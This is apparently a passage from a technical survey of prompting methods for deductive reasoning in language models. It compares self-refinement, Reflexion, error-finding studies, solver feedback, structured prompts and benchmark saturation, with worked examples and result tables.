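Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds of revision. The benefit depended heavily on the task. On dialogue responses, GPT-4's preference score was 25.4% without refinement and 74.6% with it, but on school maths the method added nothing to GPT-3.5's score and only 0.2 points each to ChatGPT's and GPT-4's. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on maths rose to more than five points.

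*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added an evaluator and a memory. After the model answers, the evaluator marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The evaluator can be a program, a set of tests or another call to the model. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and a program stores it. The model then tries again with the last few reflections in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an answer or the attempts run out.

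Reflexion improved accuracy by 14% on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, when the model had the relevant text. The evaluator judged each attempt by comparing it with the correct answer, although the model never saw that answer and Shinn and colleagues describe the gain as made without access to it.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong reveals the correct answer to a True-or-False question and rules out one option when there are three labels. With three labels, a model that got 70% of the questions right at first and guessed among the remaining labels each time it was told it was wrong would reach 85% on its second attempt and 100% on its third.

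### One round on the Mira problem

Suppose the model's first answer to Question A, whether Mira is on the day rota, stops early. It correctly derives that Mira does not work nights, but then states that no premise mentions Mira's rota and answers Uncertain. When the prompt asks for a review, the model could write:

> The solution stops too soon. It has shown that Mira does not work nights, and P4 covers anyone who does not work nights, so the next step is to apply P4.

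The rewrite adds the missing hop and gives the answer True. At the invented prices used earlier, the three calls cost about $0.0019, two and a half times as much as one zero-shot chain of thought. The worked examples that Self-Refine puts in each prompt would add to that cost.

Now suppose the model answers Question B, whether Mira owns a bicycle, correctly. It derives that Mira is on the day rota, notes that P5 covers only some of the people there, and answers Uncertain. The same review prompt could produce this:

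> The solution stops too soon. It has shown that Mira is on the day rota, and P5 connects the day rota with bicycles. Apply P5.

The rewrite applies P5 to Mira and answers True, which is wrong. The two critiques are worded almost identically, and telling the good one from the bad one requires a careful reading of "some". An answer of Uncertain is especially vulnerable to bad critiques because there is no proof to support it, and a critic can always object that the model stopped too soon. Requiring the critique to quote each premise it relies on would at least show the model the word "some" again.

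### When revision raises accuracy

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is then

a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × r

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a) × r is greater than a × h, where a is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is 60%, r has to be more than 1.5 times h. If a is 90%, r has to be more than nine times h, so a stronger model needs a much more reliable critic.

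Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision with and without knowledge of the right answer. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of revision on GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Test set | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised, no outside feedback |
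|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

In the fourth column, a program used the correct answer to decide when to stop. This makes h zero, so accuracy cannot fall. Some earlier papers, including *Reflexion*, had reported gains obtained this way. Without the correct answer, every score fell. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions, and when it switched, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected mistakes. Huang and colleagues attribute the large drop on CommonSenseQA to wrong options that sound relevant, which the model tends to switch to when asked to review its answer.

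Huang and colleagues also found that one reported gain came from a poor first prompt. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model must write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts. Madaan and colleagues reported that refinement raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%, but their feedback prompt explained the task more fully than their first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% after a single call and fell to 75.1% after revision.

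These results come from 2023 models, and none of the test sets measures deductive reasoning. The GPT-4 scores also come from only 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

### Revision against repeated sampling

Even a revision method that improves on the first answer may be a poor use of tokens. Mirzaei compared seven methods with self-consistency at matched token use, counting every token generated, including critiques and reflections. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. No method had access to the correct answers.

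Reflexion normally stops when the model judges its own answer correct, so Mirzaei added a forced version that always reflects and retries three times. Best-of-8 samples eight answers and asks the model to pick one. Only four of the seven methods ran at 7 billion parameters, which leaves 36 comparisons. The table shows how far each method's accuracy was above or below that of a self-consistency vote using the same number of tokens.

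| Method | Calls | Comparisons | Difference in points | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 6 | −1.5 to +5.7 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 1 | 4 | −1.7 to +4.9 | 0 |
| Reflexion | 1 to 10 | 4 | −1.5 to +3.9 | 0 |
| Debate | 9 | 4 | −5.6 to −2.3 | 0 |
| Self-Refine | 7 | 6 | −6.3 to −3.6 | 3 |
| Forced Reflexion | 7 | 6 | −10.1 to −4.2 | 4 |
| Best-of-8 | 9 | 6 | −14.1 to −2.4 | 3 |

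No method was significantly better than the vote, and in ten comparisons the method was significantly worse. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine was 3.6 points below the vote on GSM8K and 6.3 below on MATH-500, while forced Reflexion was 5.5 and 10.1 points below.

Self-Refine scored the same as a single chain of thought in five of its six comparisons. On GSM8K with the largest model, both scored 88.7%, but Self-Refine generated 1,374 tokens per question while the single chain generated 291. Either the rewrites rarely changed an answer, or they corrected as many answers as they made wrong.

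Ordinary Reflexion looks better in the table partly because it often didn't retry. The smallest model marked its first answer correct on every question and never retried, so reflection can't explain why it scored 74.0% on GSM8K with Reflexion and 72.0% with plain chain of thought. The 3-billion-parameter model retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions. A test of any method that decides when to act should therefore report how often the method acts.

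Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test of self-judgement because the model's choice can be compared with a majority vote over the same eight answers. The vote beat the smallest model's choice by 8.0 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500. With the largest model, the gaps shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, and these remaining differences could be due to chance. The gaps shrank mostly because the largest model agreed with the majority more often. When it disagreed and exactly one of the two answers was right, the model's choice was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500.

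Only two of the ten losses remain significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. The 1,024-token limit on each call also affected some results. When Mirzaei kept only the MATH-500 questions that every method answered, Self-Refine's deficit on the largest model shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant. Counting only generated tokens, however, favours methods that feed earlier output back to the model.

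More importantly for deduction, the questions were all arithmetic or competition mathematics, and the models were small. Voting helps less when there are only two or three possible labels, so repeated sampling may be a weaker alternative to revision on a deductive test set.

### Finding a reasoning error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Of the 300 chains from LogicalDeduction, the object-ordering test, 294 contained a mistake and only 45 reached the right option, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from flawed reasoning.

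People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but the models were much worse at finding them. On the LogicalDeduction chains, GPT-4 found the first mistake, or correctly reported none, 40.7% of the time when it saw the whole chain. Its accuracy rose to 67.7% when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step, but was only 10.3% when it reasoned about each step before giving a verdict. Tyen and colleagues suggest that writing more about each step gives the model more chances to report a mistake where there is none. GPT-4's best average over all five tasks was 52.9%.

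Fixing a mistake was easier once its location was known. The researchers deleted the first bad step and had PaLM 2 continue from there. On LogicalDeduction, this corrected 36.9% of the wrong answers and made 11.4% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected 21.6% of the wrong answers, so trying again accounted for much of the benefit.

By the formula above, those repair and spoiling rates would lower accuracy for any model that was already right more than 76% of the time. A current model would probably spoil fewer answers, because more of its right answers would come from sound reasoning that needs no restart.

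In *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simplified the checking task to single reasoning steps. Each of their 4,640 items is one step with its premises and conclusion marked, and half contain a fallacy, drawn from 232 types. Formal fallacies have an invalid structure, such as inferring that it is sunny from "if it is sunny, I'll hike" and "I'll hike". Informal fallacies go wrong in their content, for example by using an ambiguous word.

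Deduction depends mainly on catching formal fallacies. GPT-3.5 judged 74.1% of the formal items correctly, compared with 87.9% of the informal ones, and Llama 2 70B showed a similar gap. GPT-4 scored 88.2% on the formal items, but only 84.2% on those about words such as "all" and "some". GPT-4 had drafted the fallacious steps before experts revised them, so its score may not carry over to other text.

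Even 88.2% accuracy is low for checking a whole proof. If the errors are independent, a checker with that accuracy judges every step correctly in 69% of three-step proofs and 28% of ten-step proofs. When the prompt explained the relevant fallacy, GPT-3.5's overall accuracy fell from 81.0% to 75.4%, and GPT-4's barely changed.

### IFDNS: revising the extracted rules

*IFDNS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies self-criticism before the model answers. It builds on Logic-of-Thought, which extracts conditions from the text, uses a program to derive more and adds them to the prompt. In IFDNS, the model scores its extracted sentences from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness, then rewrites them. After three rounds, it does the same with the formulas. A program then combines the formulas, and the model translates the results into English, puts the premises in a convenient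 order and answers.

The method is partly symbolic, but its feedback isn't, because the scores come from the model and no solver checks the extraction.

With GPT-4o, adding IFDNS to chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.7% on PrOntoQA, from 79.9% to 83.0% on ProofWriter and from 85.6% to 91.9% on FOLIO. The feedback rounds account for only part of these gains, since accuracy on PrOntoQA was already 89.5% without them. On RuleTaker, plain chain-of-thought scored 75.2%, IFDNS without feedback 71.4% and the full method 79.0%, so adding poorly extracted rules may have been worse than adding none. With about 200 questions per test set, the differences between the versions with and without feedback could be due to chance.

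These results suggest that self-criticism may be more useful for comparing an extracted rule with its source sentence than for judging a finished proof. They don't show that the benefit justifies the extra calls. Three rounds at each of two stages bring the total to between 11 and 17 calls, depending on whether the model scores and rewrites in the same call, while the largest vote in the comparison used five chains. IFDNS with a single chain of thought beat that vote on five of six test sets with GPT-4o, but lost on ProofWriter.

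### Evidence from newer models

Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. In the formula above, a rises and r falls, and both changes make revision less worthwhile. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also struggled to locate the first mistake in a student's math solution, even when given a correct solution for comparison.

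Models may have difficulty correcting an answer partly because it is their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports Tsui's finding that 14 open models without reasoning training failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when the prompt presented them as someone else's. This is a reason to review an answer in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it.

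There is also evidence that models can correct themselves while they are still reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in chains of thought on maths problems. Several open models, including some without training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors as they continued. Silver and colleagues suggest that reasoning models amplify an ability that ordinary models already have. If so, a reasoning model has already revised some of its work before it answers, which leaves less for a separate revision call to fix.

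Extra revision can still help such a model. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested Phi-4-reasoning on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Revision raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 78.3%, but the paper does not treat the gain as statistically established. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) tried one to three rounds of self-refinement and found that mainly mid-strength models benefited, with small gains for the extra tokens used.

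Some apparent gains from revision do not come from better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in an answer's content from changes in whether a program can extract it. For example, the model may find the proof in its first response to Question A but reach the output limit just before writing "Answer: True". If the revision is short enough to finish, measured accuracy rises.

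Most of this evidence comes from small and mid-sized models, so it doesn't settle whether the largest models of late 2026 benefit from another round of revision on deductive problems. *CAP-CoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, using a critique loop to revise the prompt instead of the answer.

### Feedback from outside the model

When a model criticises its own answer, it works from the same premises and answer with the same abilities, so it can repeat the misreading that caused the error. Feedback from a solver comes from a different procedure. Although the premises of a deductive problem already determine the answer, the model can still learn from the solver, which has carried out a computation that the model skipped or got wrong.

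Suppose the model translates P4 with DayRota(x) but writes the statement in Question A as DayRota(mira, monday). A solver that requires each symbol to have a fixed number of terms will reject this and return an error message naming the symbol. The message shows that something is wrong and where to look, information that Tyen and colleagues found models lacked. A translation without such errors produces no message, so nothing prompts the model to change it. This feedback therefore raises the repair rate without raising the spoiling rate much.

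*Logic-LM* uses error messages in this way. The Hybrid Reasoning method in *Prove What You Can* goes further and changes an Uncertain answer only when Prover9 finds a proof. The bad critique of Question B would have no effect there if the formulas were correct.

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) tested a revision loop with outside feedback, which raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. Models translated logic problems into answer set programs and revised them after errors such as failed compilation or contradictory rules. DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, needed an average of 5.4 revisions, while stronger reasoning models made better use of the loop. Some of the feedback still came from a model, which could reject a program even if it ran.

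A mistranslation that still runs, such as P5 with "all" instead of "some", produces no error message, so the loop does not correct it unless another check catches it.

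## Which gains survive a change of model

Newer models have replaced nearly all the models on which the gains described so far were measured. Asking for step-by-step reasoning adds almost nothing on models that already reason. Solvers and code still help, even on models from mid-2026, when a problem has too many possibilities to work through in writing. The gains from structured prompts fall somewhere between these two, but there is less evidence on them.

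### Asking for reasoning when the model already reasons

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice test sets. They tested 27 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and scored 480,927 answers. The same program extracted every answer, and the temperature was always zero. The test sets mostly don't test deduction. They cover subjects such as medicine, physics, competition maths and industrial sensors, and many questions depend on knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply.

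Five of the techniques prompt the model to reason: zero-shot CoT, two variants of it (think as a reliability engineer, or reason inductively), Plan-and-Solve, and an analogical prompt that has the model write similar solved questions first. The others are direct prompting, a direct prompt repeated several times, and Self-Generate, in which the model writes a background document and then answers from it.

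Only 12 configurations were tested with all eight techniques. Eight of them, from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, ran without built-in reasoning. The other four, two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models, have built-in reasoning. The table shows mean accuracy and the change, in points, from direct prompting.

| Technique | No built-in reasoning | Change | Built-in reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
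| Direct | 48.3% | | 70.8% | |
| Analogical | 53.0% | +4.69 | 70.5% | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 52.9% | +4.61 | 70.3% | −0.51 |
| CoT | 52.7% | +4.41 | 70.7% | −0.14 |
| CoT, as an engineer | 52.5% | +4.25 | 70.3% | −0.50 |
| CoT, inductive | 52.2% | +3.92 | 70.7% | −0.17 |
| Self-Generate | 47.2% | −1.09 | 67.9% | −2.95 |
| Repeated prompt | 47.1% | −1.15 | 70.5% | −0.39 |

All five prompts that asked for reasoning helped models without built-in reasoning, with no significant differences among them, but none helped the reasoning models. Self-Generate was the only technique that clearly lowered accuracy on those models. On a deductive task, it would also make the model more likely to add its own premises.

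Switching on a model's built-in reasoning had a larger effect than any prompt, but the gain varied by model. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.9% for GPT-5.4 and only from 68.1% to 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Allowing eight times as many reasoning tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 points, largely because the models left most of the allowance unused. At the higher setting, GPT-5.4 used an average of 590 reasoning tokens per question, which would cost $0.0059 at the invented prices. At the lower setting, Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 406 and scored the same as with no reasoning.

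The commercial reasoning models received only the direct prompt, so the finding that prompts add nothing is based on four open models. Answer extraction affected scores more than any prompting technique did. The analogical prompt's score changed by more than 30 points depending on whether the program used the first or the last answer in the output.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the Wharton School, found similar results. It tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. Compared with telling the model to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. These three reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to respond when told to think step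 by step.

The five models without built-in reasoning improved by 4.4 to 13.5 points on average, though the smallest gain was not significant. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2 points, a loss that a single run would not have shown. The longer responses therefore introduced occasional errors on questions the model otherwise got right. Like the models that Sypherd and colleagues tested, many of these models wrote short reasoning when the prompt neither asked for it nor ruled it out.

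Worked examples can lower the accuracy of a model trained to reason. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on GSM8K, so the evidence is from arithmetic. Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, scored 83.8% when given only the problem and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step" added. With solved examples from the dataset, it scored at most 74.2%. With examples it had generated itself, it scored 85.5%, which suggests that copying an unfamiliar style caused the drop. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, improved from 67.3% with only the problem to about 80% with the dataset's examples.

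New methods are usually compared with few-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. On a model like Mathstral, a method could score ten points higher than few-shot CoT and still do no better than prompting with the question alone.

Prompts still matter for some reasoning models. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven open models on science, maths and truthfulness questions with three prompts, and the ranking of the models changed with the prompt. The largest Gemma 4 model did best with a zero-shot prompt, while a smaller one came close to it with few-shot CoT. But some of the failures were due to formatting. Phi-4-Reasoning often wrote long traces in which the scoring program could not find a final answer.

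### The ranking on deductive tasks

None of those studies used the deductive test sets. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on five of these sets with four models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their own method, HBLR, has two parts.

The first is selective translation. A filter picks out sentences with a plain logical form, such as "if ... then" or "all", and the model turns them into formulas. In response to another prompt, the model compares each formula with its sentence, and the original wording replaces any doubtful formula. With GPT-4, an average of about 16% of the input stayed in ordinary language, ranging from 3% on LogicalDeduction to 37% on AR-LSAT.

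The model then applies backward chaining to this mixture, without a solver. It answers True when a premise establishes the current supposition, False when a premise contradicts it, and Unknown when it reaches a step limit. As with a solver, Unknown may mean only that the search stopped too soon.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with means calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | Test set | Direct | CoT | Logic-LM | SymbCoT | HBLR |
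|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | PrOntoQA | 46.0 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | ProofWriter | 36.5 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | FOLIO | 45.1 | 57.4 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | LogicalDeduction | 39.2 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 45.9 | 49.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | AR-LSAT | 20.3 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | **Mean** | 37.4 | 47.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | PrOntoQA | 77.4 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
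| GPT-4 | ProofWriter | 52.7 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | FOLIO | 70.6 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4 | LogicalDeduction | 71.3 | 75.3 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4 | AR-LSAT | 34.4 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 37.2 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4 | **Mean** | 61.3 | 69.1 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | PrOntoQA | 74.9 | 97.7 | 87.8 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ProofWriter | 54.5 | 56.8 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 89.5 |
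| DeepSeek-V3 | FOLIO | 68.4 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 77.8 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LogicalDeduction | 67.3 | 72.7 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | AR-LSAT | 36.2 | 42.5 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | **Mean** | 60.2 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | PrOntoQA | 97.3 | 99.6 | 84.2 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ProofWriter | 82.5 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FOLIO | 88.1 | 93.0 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 95.6 |
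| DeepSeek-R1 | LogicalDeduction | 76.2 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AR-LSAT | 60.4 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 70.9 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | **Mean** | 80.9 | 88.4 | 80.5 | 88.2 | 94.7 |

HBLR comes first everywhere except on LogicalDeduction with GPT-3.5, but the second-place method varies by model. On GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, either Logic-LM or SymbCoT, the two older structured methods, comes second on every test set. On DeepSeek-R1, plain CoT comes second on PrOntoQA, FOLIO and AR-LSAT. Li and colleagues conclude that full translation may add noise that cancels its benefits once the model reasons well.

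The means support a weaker version of that claim. CoT clearly overtook Logic-LM on DeepSeek-R1, by 7.9 points, but it drew level with SymbCoT, with a lead of 0.2. (The averages that Li and colleagues publish for the two DeepSeek models are off by 0.4 points in three of six cases, which doesn't change the order.)

HBLR's lead over CoT fell by more than half, from 13.9 points on DeepSeek-V3 to 6.3 on DeepSeek-R1, because CoT improved more with the change of model. CoT improved by 19.6 points and HBLR by 12.0. Direct prompting improved the most, by 20.7 points, while SymbCoT improved by 9.3 and Logic-LM by 5.8.

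It is also unclear which part of HBLR produced the remaining lead. On GPT-4, replacing backward with forward reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, so more than half of the 14-point gain over CoT came from translation and checking. Li and colleagues give no such breakdown for DeepSeek-R1. HBLR also needs several prompts where CoT needs one, and the comparison doesn't include CoT with a vote over several chains.

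### What training replaces

Training on long chains of reasoning probably makes a model reason step by step without a CoT prompt, so adding the prompt changes little. The same training may also provide part of what a structured prompt adds, such as keeping track of derived facts and rechecking steps. But it doesn't give the model a solver, which searches by a fixed procedure and reliably tracks its progress. The training also can't help a solver that receives a wrong formula.

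An experiment on the internal states of two small models suggests how training could do this. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found that CoT raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 69% over 25 tasks. When they instead prompted the model for a direct answer and adjusted its internal state once, just before it gave a short answer, accuracy reached 85% with a tenth of CoT's tokens. The adjustment for each question came from states already known to lead to right or wrong answers to that question, so the method can't be used on a new problem. The result does show that a small model can reach many of these answers without a long written chain, and Mehrafarin and Konstas propose training models towards the states that produce them.

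Several results on deduction fit the explanation. On FOLIO, Logic-LM scored 72.5% with both DeepSeek models while CoT rose from 74.6% to 93.0%, which would be expected if translation limited Logic-LM's accuracy and the new training hadn't improved translation. *Prove What You Can* compared five models with native reasoning on, and found that asking for CoT added about one point on FOLIO while using Prover9 added more than eight. Symbolic-Aided CoT beat ordinary CoT on PrOntoQA by 15 points with Llama 3.1 8B but by less than one with Qwen3 14B.

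Two other results, both with DeepSeek-R1, don't fit this pattern. The model reasons whether or not the prompt asks it to, yet CoT beat direct prompting by 7.5 points on average and by 16.5 on AR-LSAT. The instruction to answer directly may have shortened its reasoning, but this is a guess without counts of reasoning tokens. Logic-LM with DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 84.2% on PrOntoQA, although that dataset's sentences are the easiest to translate. The cause may be Pyke's notation, which Logic-LM uses there, rather than translation in general, since newer models scored 100% with first-order logic and Prover9.

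The most awkward evidence comes from an independent comparison of CoT with SymbCoT on two more recent open models, in *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026).

| Test set | Gemma 3 27B: CoT | Gemma 3 27B: SymbCoT | Qwen3 4B: CoT | Qwen3 4B: SymbCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 81.2% | 76.1% | 88.0% | 76.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | 84.3% | 86.0% | 96.0% | 74.0% |
| AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 28.7% | 84.8% | 17.8% |

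SymbCoT lost five of the six comparisons. Gemma 3 27B has no special training in long reasoning, so SymbCoT can't have lost because such training had already given the model the same gains. Model size may also matter. In Li and colleagues' results, SymbCoT's average lead over CoT was 3.4 points on GPT-3.5, 7.9 on GPT-4 and 10.1 on DeepSeek-V3, but it disappeared on DeepSeek-R1. A structured method may help only when a model is strong enough to follow the format correctly but not so strong that it would reason as well without the method. If so, a gain on one model is weak evidence of a gain on a smaller model or a better one.

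The same table casts some doubt on HBLR's remaining lead. Qwen3 4B scored 96.0% on LogicalDeduction with plain CoT, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored only 86.5% with CoT in Li and colleagues' test. Something in the set-up probably lowered DeepSeek-R1's score, and HBLR's 13-point gain there may come partly from fixing that problem. Qwen3 4B's 84.8% on AR-LSAT is harder to trust, because its score dropped to 36.5% when Thatikonda and colleagues let it use more computation, which should have helped.

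### Whether the test sets can still show a gain

With DeepSeek-R1, CoT already scores 99.6% on PrOntoQA, so no method could improve on that by even half a percentage point. In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how common such high scores are by giving three models from 2026, all at maximum reasoning effort, 200 questions from each of seven logic test sets.

| Test set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
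|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| SATBench | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| LogicBench | 87.0% | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| FOLIO | 85.0% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Multi-LogiEval | 81.0% | 79.5% | 69.0% |
| DivLogicEval | 80.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

Accuracy on TruthQuest, ZebraLogic and SATBench has no room left to improve. FOLIO seems to leave room for 15 points, but much of that may not be real. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's logical formulas, and correcting the labels changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. If some of the models' remaining errors are actually mistakes in the answer key, a method that reasons better could score lower.

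The scores also clash with DeepSeek-R1's. Li and colleagues report 93.0% for that 2025 model on FOLIO with CoT, seven or eight points above three much newer models. The two tests probably used different questions or different versions of the labels. Either way, HBLR's 95.6% is not evidence that it would improve on the 2026 models.

A test set that is too easy for the best models can still be useful for ranking models, unless most models also score highly on it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) call the first case a ceiling, where the top two or three models score around 95% or more, and the second a loss of discrimination, where most models score above 90%. For comparing two prompts on a single model, though, only that model's own ceiling matters.

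The ProofGrid test suite tests whether models can write proofs rather than just give labels. The models write each proof in a small formal language that fits in a short prompt, and a program finds the first real error. ProofGrid separates models that score similarly on other tests. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all score between 87% and 92% on MATH-500, but they score 35%, 49% and 94% respectively on one of ProofGrid's simpler proof-writing tasks. No model yet solves the hardest tasks.

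Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who compare models rather than prompting methods, find that models often write a faulty step into a proof and then reject the same step when given it alone. Methods that check single steps could therefore still help, even with models that gain nothing from being asked to reason.

### Solvers and code on the newest problems

Zhang and colleagues also wrote harder problems. They had language models add complications to puzzles written by students, then had two models translate each finished problem into formulas that solvers used to compute the answer. A human expert oversaw the checking. HyperLogic-Hard has 100 of these problems, in Chinese, with backgrounds averaging 8,700 characters. The tested models answered them in one call, then with a computer where they could write and run code, and then with code plus a library for stating logic problems.

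| Model | Direct answer | With code | With code and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |

Every model was already reasoning at its highest setting, and using code still raised their scores by 17 to 40 points. This is the clearest evidence that computation outside the model remains useful after a change of model. The comparison does not control for the resources used, since each attempt with code could run for up to three hours.

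The models' errors point to search as the main weakness. On HyperLogic-Base, an easier set of 195 problems, between 50% and 64% of each model's errors consisted of missing a possible case or including an impossible one. Misreading a rule accounted for 12% to 26%. (Another language model did the sorting, so these shares are approximate.)

Translation also remains a weak point. The logic library improved five models and made two worse, with DeepSeek V4 Pro losing six points. When given the choice, most models wrote ordinary Python that listed the possibilities and discarded the ones that broke a rule. Models can therefore benefit from writing a program without using a formal logic language, which may not be the best option for some of them.

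GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 produced the translations behind the answer key, and they have the highest scores for direct answers. If both misread a problem in the same way and the expert missed it, the error would raise their scores. The gain from code on the other five models doesn't depend on this possible advantage.

The median number of reasoning tokens per problem on HyperLogic-Base ranged from 15,200 to 52,700 across models. At the invented prices, those tokens cost $0.15 to $0.53, while the long worked examples that Symbolic-Aided CoT needs cost $0.0024, so prompt length hardly affects the total cost for problems of this kind. More reasoning tokens did not go with better results. GLM-5.3 used the most and had the second-lowest score of the seven models, while Claude Opus 5 used 16,100 and had the second-highest.

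### Prompts that a model writes

If the best prompt changes with the model, a program can write a new prompt for each model. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to do this. The trained model reads ten questions, another model's responses and whether each response was right, then writes one prompt for all later questions of that kind. Its training reward is the accuracy that the prompt produces.

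Singhal and colleagues trained three such prompt writers on puzzles, mixed reasoning problems and planning, then tested them on JustLogic, a deductive test set with the labels True, False and Uncertain. GPT-OSS 20B answered the questions at low reasoning effort.

| Source of the prompt | Accuracy on JustLogic |
|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 48.4% |
| The prompt writer before training | 50.0% |
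| The three trained prompt writers | 53.0% to 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.4% |
| TextGrad | 58.4% |
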